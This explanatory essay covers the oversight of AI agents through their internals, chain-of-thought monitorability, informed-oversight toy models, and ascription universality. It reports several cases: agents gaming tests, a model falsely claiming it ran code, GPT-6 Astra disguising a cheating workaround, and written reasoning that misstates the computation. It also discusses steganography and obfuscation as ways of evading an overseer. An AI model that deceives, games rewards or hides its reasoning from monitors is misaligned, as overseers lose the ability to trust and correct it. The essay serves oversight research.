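# Overseeing an AI agent by inspecting its internal computation

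## What does an overseer see when it looks inside an agent?

An AI agent is a system that works through a task on its own, writing and running code, searching for information, and sending messages until it finishes or gives up. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from the input it receives. An overseer evaluates those actions, and may be a person, another AI model, or some combination of people and models. Most overseers work from the outside, looking at what the agent produced and, if they want to know why, asking it or reading its written reasoning. An overseer can also inspect the computation behind the action, using the numbers inside the neural network or some other record of how the output came about. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early reason for doing this when he described the informed oversight problem, which is how to reward an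 agent correctly when it may have used facts its overseer has not noticed. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were training language models to read the internals of other language models.

### One claim, three ways to check it

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that computes delivery charges. The agent submits a patch and writes in a note that it fixed a rounding error and ran the tests, which all passed.

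The overseer can judge the output by reading the patch, running the tests itself, and trying a few orders that the tests do not cover. Often that is enough to tell whether the bug is fixed. But the agent may never have found the rounding error, and may instead have written code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected charge for each, so that the tests pass. A careful overseer would probably notice this in ten lines of code, but could easily miss it in several thousand lines written by an agent that programs better than the overseer does.

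The overseer can also read the agent's explanation, which consists of the note, any reasoning text, and its answers to follow-up questions. But the answer to "did you really run the tests?" comes from the same system that wrote the note.

Or it can inspect the computation. The network passed through a definite series of internal states while it wrote that the tests pass. Those states may differ according to whether the agent was repeating a result from earlier in its session or making up a likely one, and an overseer with the right tools could look for the difference. (A full log of the agent's commands would show whether the tests ran, with no need to look inside the network. It would not show whether the agent misread an error message or knew that its claim was false.)

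*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a case in which the language model Qwen3.6-27B told a user that it had run some code when it had not, and maintained the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers had also trained the same network to answer questions in a separate role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and activations and is rewarded only for being accurate about the assistant. The observer identified the false claim, but it had access to the whole conversation as well as the internals, so this case doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

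The general reason to look inside an agent is that its behaviour doesn't fully reveal how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can match on every input and output and still work in very different ways. One may rely on features that hold up in new situations, while the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Telling them apart before something goes wrong requires access to the model's internals (white-box access), but many overseers can see only inputs and outputs (black-box access).

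### Weights, activations and the text in between

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that determine those operations. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations. The weights are a little like the text of a program, and the activations are like the contents of its memory during one run. A person can't understand either just by reading the raw numbers.

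A computation trace is a record of the steps or internal states through which a system reached an output. It can be a raw dump of activations or a map of which internal steps fed into which. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of the second kind. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Inside the network, they found a representation of the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then a separate one of the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A network can hold information without using it, but the swap showed that the model was using the Texas representation to reach its answer.

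Then there is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort everything a monitor might see into four access tiers, ordered by closeness to the computation. Applied to the delivery-charge agent, with invented contents, they look like this:

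| Tier | What the overseer receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, attention patterns, causal pathways | The network's states as it wrote that the tests pass |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The reasoning tokens exactly as the model generated them | "The tests need a database I can't reach. They would probably pass." |
| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summary or filtered version that the provider releases instead | "Reviewed the fix and considered the tests." |
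| IV. User-facing explanation | The final account in the interface or report | "Fixed the rounding error and ran the tests; all pass." |

Each step down the table can lose or distort information. A provider's summary, for example, may omit the hesitation and backtracking that would have shown a monitor how unsure the model was. The first tier lists things that occur during a run, so it doesn't include the weights, but an overseer who has the weights can run the model again and record anything in that tier.

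The chain of thought belongs to the second tier because it is output. The model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer. Reading it can be very useful, but an overseer who does so is reading what the agent wrote, not inspecting the computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) likewise locates the computation in the model's changing internal states and says that the visible text may omit or distort what influenced the answer.

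### How far the written reasoning can mislead

Anthropic's researchers found a mismatch between how a model did a sum and how it said it did it. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way, so it was not necessarily hiding anything. In a second case, which looks worse, the model was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers' tools found no evidence of. However, those tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so they may have missed the calculation.

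Other researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, even if it omits some internal steps. A common test is to include an answer in the prompt as a hint and, when the model adopts that answer, check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint's influence. In results the paper reviews, the text mentioned it in about 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, since a chain of thought may omit the hint but still report steps that helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain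 of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 217 rest a central claim on the text reflecting what the model computed.

A decent counterargument is that a model's text can carry intermediate results that the model could not otherwise have kept track of, because each token it writes goes back in as input for the next one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a proposal to treat the chain of thought as an "externalized computational state". On a long enough problem, then, an agent would have to write out its reasoning, and an overseer could read it. This is less reassuring the more the agent can do without writing anything down.

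OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines chain-of-thought monitorability as the extent to which a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. In the tests, Astra performed a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. When it saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

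Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when the chains of thought were longer, but not in every case. In some health questions, information the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that didn't seem to depend on that information. In a coding test with impossible tasks, Astra often described a cheating workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. From actions alone, Astra was easier to monitor than Sol.

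OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning, which directly weakens the argument from necessity. The company cautions that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, that it has seen no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside unrelated text, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol did. These are fair points about how dangerous Astra is, but they do not explain the decrease, which also appeared when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought, and it names activation monitoring as one alternative under investigation.

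Future designs could make a model's reasoning text even less informative. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal states through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them, less because of Astra's own reasoning than because other companies might follow and go further, until models reasoned in steps that people could not understand at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over what its reasoning text contains.

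### Who does the looking, and what for

*AI Oversight*, a 2022 reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defines oversight as using access to a model's internals to check that it is not misaligned (pursuing ends its developers did not intend), even if its behaviour in training looks fine. The overseer could be a human, an AI, or a human with an AI's help.

The most obvious overseer is a person with tools, but a person is also the slowest. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the internal pathways behind a single prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent at work may produce thousands of words in minutes. This has led to interest in using AI systems to interpret a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation,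 while a sparse autoencoder splits it into a small number of features, each with a short label for a person or another model to interpret. It is still unclear how much such tools add. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave all three to an AI agent that had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of them improved on reading the transcript alone, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour for an investigator to find.

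The agent's own network, in a separate role, can also read the agent's internals, as the observer did with the code that never ran. Any overseer can get help, which makes it an amplified overseer. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, hands them to many copies of a model, and combines the answers, so that the group can judge work that is too hard for the person alone. Developers can then train a new model to match the group's judgments and repeat the process with that model as the helper. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it. Neither scheme requires looking inside the agent, but in both, the helpers may have access to its internals that the person could not use unaided.

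How accurate a reading of an agent's internals must be depends on its use. If it feeds into a reward during training, it has to be right about the actions it scores, because the agent will learn from wrong scores as readily as from correct ones. An alarm during use can be much cruder, since it only has to detect one kind of problem and can pass doubtful cases to someone else, but it must run with little compute on everything the agent does. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra inside the company, which relies on text and actions, alerts people who can stop the work. An audit before release can take days over one model and combine several methods, but it has to find problems that nobody has yet described.

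All of these uses require the overseer to interpret what it sees, and access does not guarantee that it can. In a test that favored the overseer, Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade analyses of security flaws by DeepSeek-14B, a much smaller model. The jurors saw the code, the full reasoning trace, the final answer and the correct answer. They labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, and matched the human label 42% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. In one case DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. The jury accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels far better than the jury did, so the jury failed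 despite having enough information.

The jurors were almost certainly stronger models overall than the one they judged, which suggests that general capability is not enough for good oversight. It is less clear whether an overseer must be at least as capable as the agent, or whether access to the agent's computation can make up for lower capability. An overseer that cannot follow an argument about memory overflow may not understand it any better after reading the internal states in which the agent worked it out. But finding out that an agent ran no tests should take less skill than fixing the function it was supposed to fix, provided that the agent's internal states represent that fact in a form the overseer can read.

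## Why can a smarter overseer still misjudge an agent it cannot see into?

An overseer that is weaker than its agent can easily misjudge the agent's work. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe training one system to write answers that a second system cannot tell from a human's. If the second system understands grammar but not content, the first learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still treated how much smarter the judge would have to be as an open question. In Christiano's informed oversight problem, from early 2016, the overseer is strictly more powerful than the agent and better informed about the world, but it can still end up rewarding the wrong thing.

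Agent A receives an input x, such as a question or an assignment, and produces an output A(x). Overseer B sees x and A(x) and gives A a numerical reward, B(x, A(x)). Training searches for a policy that earns a high reward. But B cares about U(x, A(x)), the real value of the output, which it can only estimate. The problem is to train A to do as well on U as its abilities allow.

Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which deals with cases where human feedback is too expensive to give often. In informed oversight, feedback may be cheap, but the supervised system is complex and may be deceptive.

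### When a better-informed overseer is enough

In a slightly earlier post, "Adequate oversight", Christiano had given an argument that a better-informed overseer suffices. It treats A and B as ideal Bayesian reasoners, meaning that they assign probabilities to everything, update them correctly on evidence, and see every consequence of what they know at once. Suppose B knows everything A knows, and perhaps more, and sets the reward equal to its own best estimate of U. A has to choose its output before it sees the reward, so it has to predict B's estimate. Because B's information includes A's, A's best prediction of B's estimate is A's own estimate of U:

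E[ E[U | B's information] | A's information ] = E[U | A's information]

Here E[U | …] is the expected value of U given some information, and the equation is the law of iterated expectations. It implies that if A maximises its expected reward, it also maximises its expected U.

Suppose A must choose between two bridge designs, and a design is worth 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. A thinks the first has a 70% chance of being sound and the second 60%. B knows from test results whether each design is sound, and rewards A accordingly. A doesn't know the results, so it expects a reward of 0.7 for the first design and 0.6 for the second. It submits the first, as it would if it cared about bridges and not about rewards. B may see from the tests that A chose badly, but A couldn't have known this, so it couldn't have used it to get more reward.

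*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states a weaker requirement, that B's estimate be "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A cannot foresee any error in it. B can be wrong about many things as long as A cannot know which ones.

### What the agent notices along the way

Real systems don't see every consequence of what they know. They have to compute, and in doing so they find things out. An agent working on an answer looks things up, tries candidates and discards most of them, and by the time it submits something it may know facts about that particular output that it did not know when it started. B might be able to discover any of those facts, but it has no special reason to look for the right one. jessicat gives this as the reason why efficiency is hard to achieve even for an overseer that is smarter than its agent: A may have thoughts, in the course of choosing, that B does not have.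 The law of iterated expectations still holds, but its premise fails, because B's information would have to include whatever A has found out by the moment it chooses. (Universality, which Christiano proposed later, describes an overseer that meets this condition.)

Christiano's main example is plagiarism. William Saunders retells it in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. A must write an original critical analysis on some topic and can use a library. The library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it while scoring A's work. A copies its analysis from a book. B may be a much better critic than A and may have read many more books, but it probably hasn't read the one A copied.

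An example with invented numbers shows how this changes A's incentives. Suppose A can write a mediocre original analysis worth 0.6 or copy a brilliant one. The brilliant analysis would be worth 1 if it were original, but a copy is worth −1. B knows that 5% of the brilliant submissions it receives are copies but cannot tell which, so its best estimate for each is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. This estimate is right on average, but A knows that its own submission is a copy. A can therefore get 0.90 for something worth −1, which is more than the 0.6 it would get for writing its own analysis.

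A good reasoner would notice that copying was spreading and lower its estimates. Once 20% of brilliant submissions are copies, B's estimate falls to 0.6, and copying gets A no more reward than honest mediocre work. But a brilliant original also gets only 0.6, so A no longer has a reason to write one. B can adjust how much it trusts brilliant submissions as a group, but it can't tell originals from copies using the submissions alone.

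Taylor and colleagues conclude that an overseer can't rely only on being smarter than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They imagine a system that writes novels and is much less intelligent than a human by most measures. It copies a novel and runs the text through a simple rewriting scheme, which is enough to defeat a text search. Any reader with the two novels side by side would spot the copying immediately, but would first have to find the original.

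In some cases of this kind, A could show B that its output is good. Suppose A must fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and B values the result only if it belongs to some complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and submits a piece of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions and the ones B finds usually don't match A's piece, so B can't tell whether the piece is good. jessicat also gives a version that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. B values a string only if the function produces it from an input that begins with 111. A can pick such an input and run the function once, but B sees only the string and would have to reverse the function to check it.

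An honest A could settle both cases by showing its work. A commenter on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same text, points out that this stops being true when the condition is reversed. Suppose B values a string only if the function does *not* produce it from any short input beginning with 111. An honest A picks a string at random and has no evidence of its honesty to offer, while a dishonest A has an input that would prove its guilt but no reason to reveal it. The commenter thinks that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting an agent to give the arguments against itself. jessicat considers having A choose its string by some provably random procedure, which would help here, but doubts that the idea would work for very different problems.

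Plagiarism is an example of the reversed case, since a writer can't easily prove that no book anywhere contains the same text. Another is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocuous. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of the image. Those bits make no visible difference to the picture, and in an honest image they would be random. A and B both know C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to C, but only C has the private key needed to read it. A properly encrypted message looks like random bits, so B has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart, even if it is more intelligent than A. According to MIRI, the time needed to embed a message may grow polynomially with the size of the problem,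 while the time needed to detect it grows exponentially, so slightly larger images could outweigh years of improvement in B.

B could refuse to reward anything it cannot vouch for, which would be safer but would give up much of what made the agent worth training. In the plagiarism case, B would have to reject every brilliant analysis whose origins it couldn't trace, including the genuine ones. It would lose even more with an agent that has learned from a large amount of experience that some action works, when neither the agent nor anyone else can easily say why. A competitor with a less careful overseer would keep these benefits. It is also unclear which actions the rule would allow, because every action has consequences that the overseer hasn't thought of.

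### Sixteen queries against four billion

Christiano also reduced the problem to a toy model in which A and B can both query an oracle, a black box, and all that matters is which queries each of them makes. A version with small numbers shows how much B could gain from seeing A's computation.

The oracle accepts two kinds of query. Given a string y of 128 bits, it returns a label of 4 bits. Given a prompt x of 4 bits followed by a string z of 32 bits, it returns a 128-bit string whose label is x. Apart from that rule, its answers are random. Given a prompt x, A must output a string y whose label is x. B wants A to find y by trying strings, and considers it cheating to get y from a query that contains z. In the library analogy, x is the topic, y is the text and z is a shelf mark. A is supposed to write something on the topic, but can instead pull a finished text on it off a shelf.

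An honest A picks strings at random and asks for their labels. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labels, so each string has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and A needs 16 queries on average. Its chance of succeeding within 16 queries is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or about 64%. A dishonest A picks any z, makes one query, and always succeeds. If A is penalised for each query or can make only a limited number, training will favour the dishonest A unless B can catch it.

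B can check with a single query that y has the right label, but an honest string and a cheating one both pass that check. To find out whether y came off a shelf, B has to go through the shelf marks, asking the oracle about x and each z in turn until y turns up. There are 2³² shelf marks, or about 4.3 billion. If A cheated, B will find the shelf after about 2.1 billion queries on average. If A was honest, B has to try every shelf mark to be sure, which takes about 268 million times as many queries as A needed to do the work honestly. Even if B could make a million times as many queries as an honest A, or 16 million, it would cover less than 0.4% of the shelves.

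If B is given the list of queries that A made, it can see what happened without making any queries of its own. An honest A leaves a list of around 16 entries, all requests for labels, while a dishonest A leaves a single entry containing a shelf mark and, next to it, the string that A went on to submit. B could use one query to confirm that entry. If the shelf marks were 42 bits long instead of 32, the blind search would take 1,024 times as many queries, but the list would stay the same length.

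The arithmetic depends on the oracle being random apart from the one rule. If all the texts on the shelves shared a visible pattern, B could recognise a cheat from y alone, and if the oracle's answers had enough structure, B might work backwards from y to z. Real libraries have catalogues and search engines, and real plagiarists leave traces of someone else's style, so seeing the queries would usually give an advantage much smaller than a factor of four billion. But cryptographic functions are designed to behave like a random oracle, so an agent with ordinary encryption software could put its overseer in nearly this position. False accusations are very unlikely in the model, because the shelves hold only 2³⁶ of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so an honest guess has a 1 in 2⁹² chance of matching one.

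Inspection can replace a very large advantage in computing power. With the list, B does not need to be as capable as A, because it only has to read sixteen lines and compare two strings. The list also clears an honest A, because B knows that the list is complete and that A did not write it. No statement by A could do this, since an A that wrote its own list could leave out the one entry that mattered.

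But the model assumes that B can read the list, which is difficult in real systems. An overseer with access to a neural network can record every activation, but the activations don't come with labels like the shelf marks on the list.

### Following the computation

The most direct remedy is to build A from a class of models whose computation B can understand. Some designs make part of that computation readable. For instance, an agent that consults an external memory leaves a list of the items it looked up, and B can compare the agent's output with each item. jessicat notes that if B could see A's thought processes, it could use all of A's information, and B's reward would again be an efficient estimate. But B would have to understand something about how A's mind works, and jessicat would prefer a solution that makes only weak assumptions about that.

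Christiano objects that such understanding isn't available in general. Programmers can obfuscate a program, rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are extremely hard to follow. B could step through every instruction of an obfuscated program and see every number it stores without learning which facts it relies on. If training can produce any program, it can produce an obfuscated one, and a complete trace would then not be enough.

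Training isn't designed to make a network's computation either obscure or clear. A network may absorb a book into its weights during training and later reproduce a passage with no visible lookup step. The obfuscated program shows that an overseer can't always understand a computation it can see. It doesn't show how often overseers will fail with the networks people actually train, which is an empirical question. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers did read a fact out of a network that nobody had designed to be readable.

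If B can't interpret A's computation, one option is to train a separate system, C, to examine it and tell B whatever bears on the quality of A's output. Language models trained to read activations are explainers of this sort. C might be as capable as A, or more so, and it can specialise in explaining. But Christiano saw an asymmetry between acting and explaining. Training shapes A's internal representations to serve A's task. If it helps A to keep track of which book a passage came from, A will learn to store that fact in a form its own later steps can use, which may not be a form C can easily read. A learns to represent the fact as a by-product of learning its task, while C has to learn how A represents it before it can explain it to B.

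So C may need to be much more capable than A, and it is hard to put a limit on how much, although the proposal was meant to need only a modest advantage. B also has to provide C's reward. If C reports that A copied from a certain book, B can check the book, but if C reports that it found nothing wrong, B can't tell whether A was honest or C missed something. B then has the same problem overseeing C that it had overseeing A. B could test C on agents in which it had planted misbehaviour, but would have to assume that C is just as good at finding misbehaviour that wasn't planted.

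### Paying the agent to explain itself

A does not have to decipher its own code, so perhaps it should explain its actions to B. In the version that Taylor and colleagues attribute to Christiano, A outputs an action a together with a report r to help B evaluate it. For a story, r might list the works it refers to or copies from. It isn't clear what form reports should take in general. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not steganography, and a format that covers both may still miss a problem the designers didn't consider.

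Incentives are the other difficulty. An A that is paid only for B's evaluation will not submit a report that lowers it. In the earlier example, admitting to a copy would turn a reward of 0.90 into −1. Christiano therefore considered adding a bonus for informativeness, so that A maximises

B + λ · Info

where Info measures how much the report tells B about the action, and λ is a number that sets how much the bonus counts. The table works through three things A might do, with invented values for B and Info.

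| What A submits | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An original analysis with a short list of influences | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| A copied analysis with no sources listed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A patchwork of fifty books with every source listed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.10 |

When λ is small, the bonus doesn't make up for what A would lose by confessing, so A copies and keeps quiet. When λ is large, A picks whatever gives it the most to report, such as a pointless patchwork of fifty books. The original analysis B wanted never scores highest, because it beats the silent copy only when λ exceeds 1.5, and by then the patchwork scores more than 3.

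With different numbers, the original could win for a middle range of λ. But to find that range, B would have to know how much A stood to gain from what it was hiding, and a λ that suited one assignment might not suit the next. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes the same two outcomes. Whenever a good explanation would lower B's evaluation, the agent tends either to take actions that can be explained well but aren't necessarily good, or to take actions that seem good and withhold the explanation. This happens because the agent is maximising a single total while controlling both the action and what there is to say about it.

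Christiano next proposed splitting up the total. Training improves a network by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the score. In principle, developers can compute two gradients, using B's evaluation to adjust only how A chooses actions and Info to adjust only how A writes reports. Training would then neither reward A for choosing actions that give it more to confess nor penalize it for confessing.

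This removes the agent's incentive to produce a patchwork, but not its incentive to produce a copy. If B reads the report before it evaluates the action, the choosing part still gets more reward from actions whose faults the reporting part fails to explain, and training will find such actions if there are any. If B evaluates the action without the report, it is uninformed again and gives a copy a reward of 0.90. If the two parts use the same internal representations, pressure to choose well-rewarded actions will shape those representations, and may leave facts that count against an action in a form the reporting part can't use. If they share no representations, the reporting part is an outside explainer and faces the same code-breaking task as C.

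Saunders's own fix is to let B learn from A's reports. B evaluates each action before reading the accompanying report, but it uses what it learned from all earlier reports, and Info counts only what is new to B. Suppose A discovers a way to copy that B can't detect. A does best by submitting the copy with a full account of the trick, because it then gets both the high evaluation and the bonus. If A tries the trick again, B recognises it and gives A neither. Explaining the trick doesn't lower A's reward for the first submission, and A gains nothing by saving the trick for later, because each submission is a separate episode and A is trained to maximise the reward of one episode at a time.

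The scheme is a neat way to realign the incentives for explaining and acting, but Saunders lists some serious limits. Each kind of explanation is rewarded only once, which makes explaining hard to learn because training usually depends on repeated reward. Explaining a trick may also be harder than performing it, so there could be a period in which A can fool B but can't yet describe how, and B can't tell that anything is wrong. The explanation also has to generalise. B learns very little about the next copied book from a report that identifies only one, but a report that describes how A disguises its copying might help B catch a whole class of cases. The scheme can't catch deceptive actions that have no such general explanation.

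Saunders's other scheme, which he calls improbable oversight, needs no explanations from A. B runs a check that has some chance, however small, of exposing a forbidden action. If the check exposes one, A receives a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. In the oracle model, B could try one random shelf mark for each string that A submits. The chance of exposing a cheat would be 1 in 2³², so if success earns a reward of 1, the penalty would have to be more than about 4.3 billion to make the expected reward from cheating negative.

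An agent that learned by trial and error would cheat around 4.3 billion times, on average, before it met that penalty, and would have become a habitual cheat long before. Saunders therefore assumes that A can model the reward scheme correctly and be deterred by something it has never experienced. This is a strong assumption about an agent that is supposed to be weaker than its overseer. Such large penalties also make an honest agent timid. In Saunders's example, A chooses to analyse an obscure blog post instead of a work of Shakespeare, because so much has been written about Shakespeare that A might repeat some of it by accident. And if A thinks it might be breaking a rule without knowing it, it has a reason to prefer actions whose faults would be hard to detect.

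B can use a smaller penalty, with smaller side effects, if it can look inside A. Saunders suggests that B could randomly check entries in a trace of A's memory instead of books in the library. Suppose the trace has a million entries, one of which reveals the copying, and B has time to read a thousand of them. B then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that entry, so a penalty of 1,000 would be enough, and A would receive it often enough to learn from it. The size of the library no longer matters, but B has to recognise that the entry shows copying.

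## What would the overseer have to know?

An overseer that knew everything its agent knew would not be fooled by a copied analysis, because it would also know which book the analysis came from. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define such an overseer. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it is better informed than any computation it has to judge. The definition is motivated by the question of whether a large enough team of people can follow any reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it. Christiano describes the definition as preliminary, and calls the property "ascription universality" partly to reserve the word "universality" for a better definition.

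The letters have new meanings from here on. C is the computation under oversight, which may be an agent's network or the whole process that trained it. A[C] is the overseer that has to judge C.

### Attributing beliefs to a computation

To compare what A[C] and C know, Christiano needs a way to attribute beliefs to each of them. For the overseer, he asks questions and treats the answers as its beliefs. If it answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, then it believes there probably are. This method would miss the beliefs of anyone who answered dishonestly or didn't speak the language. But people would build the overseer to answer questions, and they can use only the beliefs it can report.

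An agent may not report what it knows, and many computations can't answer questions at all, so Christiano allows other ways to attribute beliefs to C. An observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense, for instance that a certain line of play is won for Black. An observer can also ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327, and would have returned 0 if that number had not been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this precise, since it means asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were false. Or an observer can attribute beliefs to one part of a program, or to a program under certain conditions, for instance when a system gives different answers in English and in Spanish.

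These methods can disagree. For example, an observer who assumes that the chess program is trying to play like a human will infer from its moves what it believes humans would do. Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, but requires A[C] to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method attributes to C. A method is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the knowledge it attributes to C. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem, because all the knowledge came from the person who chose the question.

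A commenter on the post objects that, in general, nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour. The same chess moves could come from a good player trying to win or a thoroughly confused player trying to lose, so an interpreter must assume something about how rational the player is. Christiano holds that there need be no fact about what C really believes, because the definition covers every reasonable interpretation at once. He argues that interpretations that assign arbitrary beliefs to C don't make it harder to match, since those beliefs contain no information for A[C] to match. C is hard to match only because of the work it does to make its beliefs accurate. This removes the need to pick one interpretation, but the definition then depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which Christiano explains mostly by example and identifies as the definition's biggest source of informality.

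The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raises a different problem in *Nuances with ascription universality*. He imagines a system that is scheming to deceive its programmers, then replaces it with a lookup table that matches its output on every input. The table is just as deceptive but does no scheming, so a method that looks for beliefs only in the table's inner workings might find nothing wrong. Although nobody expects an AI system to be a giant table, training can store the results of a long search in a network's weights without the network itself doing any searching. Hubinger proposes also counting the beliefs of whatever produced the system. Christiano's definition allows this, because C can be an entire training process. Doing so would be demanding in practice, since an overseer that could read every part of a finished network might still need to understand how training had produced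 it.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

The obvious way to define "better informed" is to require that the overseer's estimate of every quantity be closer to the truth than the agent's. No overseer could meet this standard, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually revise some of their other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead takes the standpoint of an observer who has to decide whom to trust. One set of beliefs, E₁, epistemically dominates another, E₂, for an observer with beliefs E, if

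E[ X | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here E₁ stands for the overseer's beliefs, E₂ for the beliefs attributed to the agent, and E₁[X] for the overseer's estimate of X. Φ(E₁, E₂) is something the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer learns about what the overseer and the agent believe, its own best guess about X equals its best guess about the overseer's estimate of X. The observer always defers to the overseer, even after hearing that the agent disagrees.

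Suppose an agent submits 100 analyses, and X is 1 if an analysis is original and 0 if it is copied. While writing, the agent sometimes half-remembers a source and suspects that it is copying. One overseer sees only the finished text. Another also sees what the agent remembered and compares the text with that source.

| | Analyses | Original | Agent's estimate | Estimate from text only | Estimate with access |
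|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent remembers no source | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Agent half-remembers a source, and the text differs from it | 10 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Agent half-remembers a source, and the text resembles it | 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

If the observer knows these frequencies but nothing else about a particular analysis, it expects X to be 0.84, and both overseers' estimates average 0.84. If the observer then learns that the agent's estimate is 0.40, it expects X to be 0.40, because eight of the 20 analyses with that estimate are original. The overseer that saw only the text still gives 0.84, so the equation fails for it. The overseer with access gives 0.70 or 0.10 with equal probability, which averages 0.40, so the equation holds. If the observer also learns that this overseer's estimate is 0.70, it expects X to be 0.70, and the agent's estimate no longer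 affects its expectation.

The overseer with access is still further from the truth than the agent in four cases: the three copies in the middle row and the original in the bottom row. This is consistent with dominance because the overseer cannot tell in advance which cases these are.

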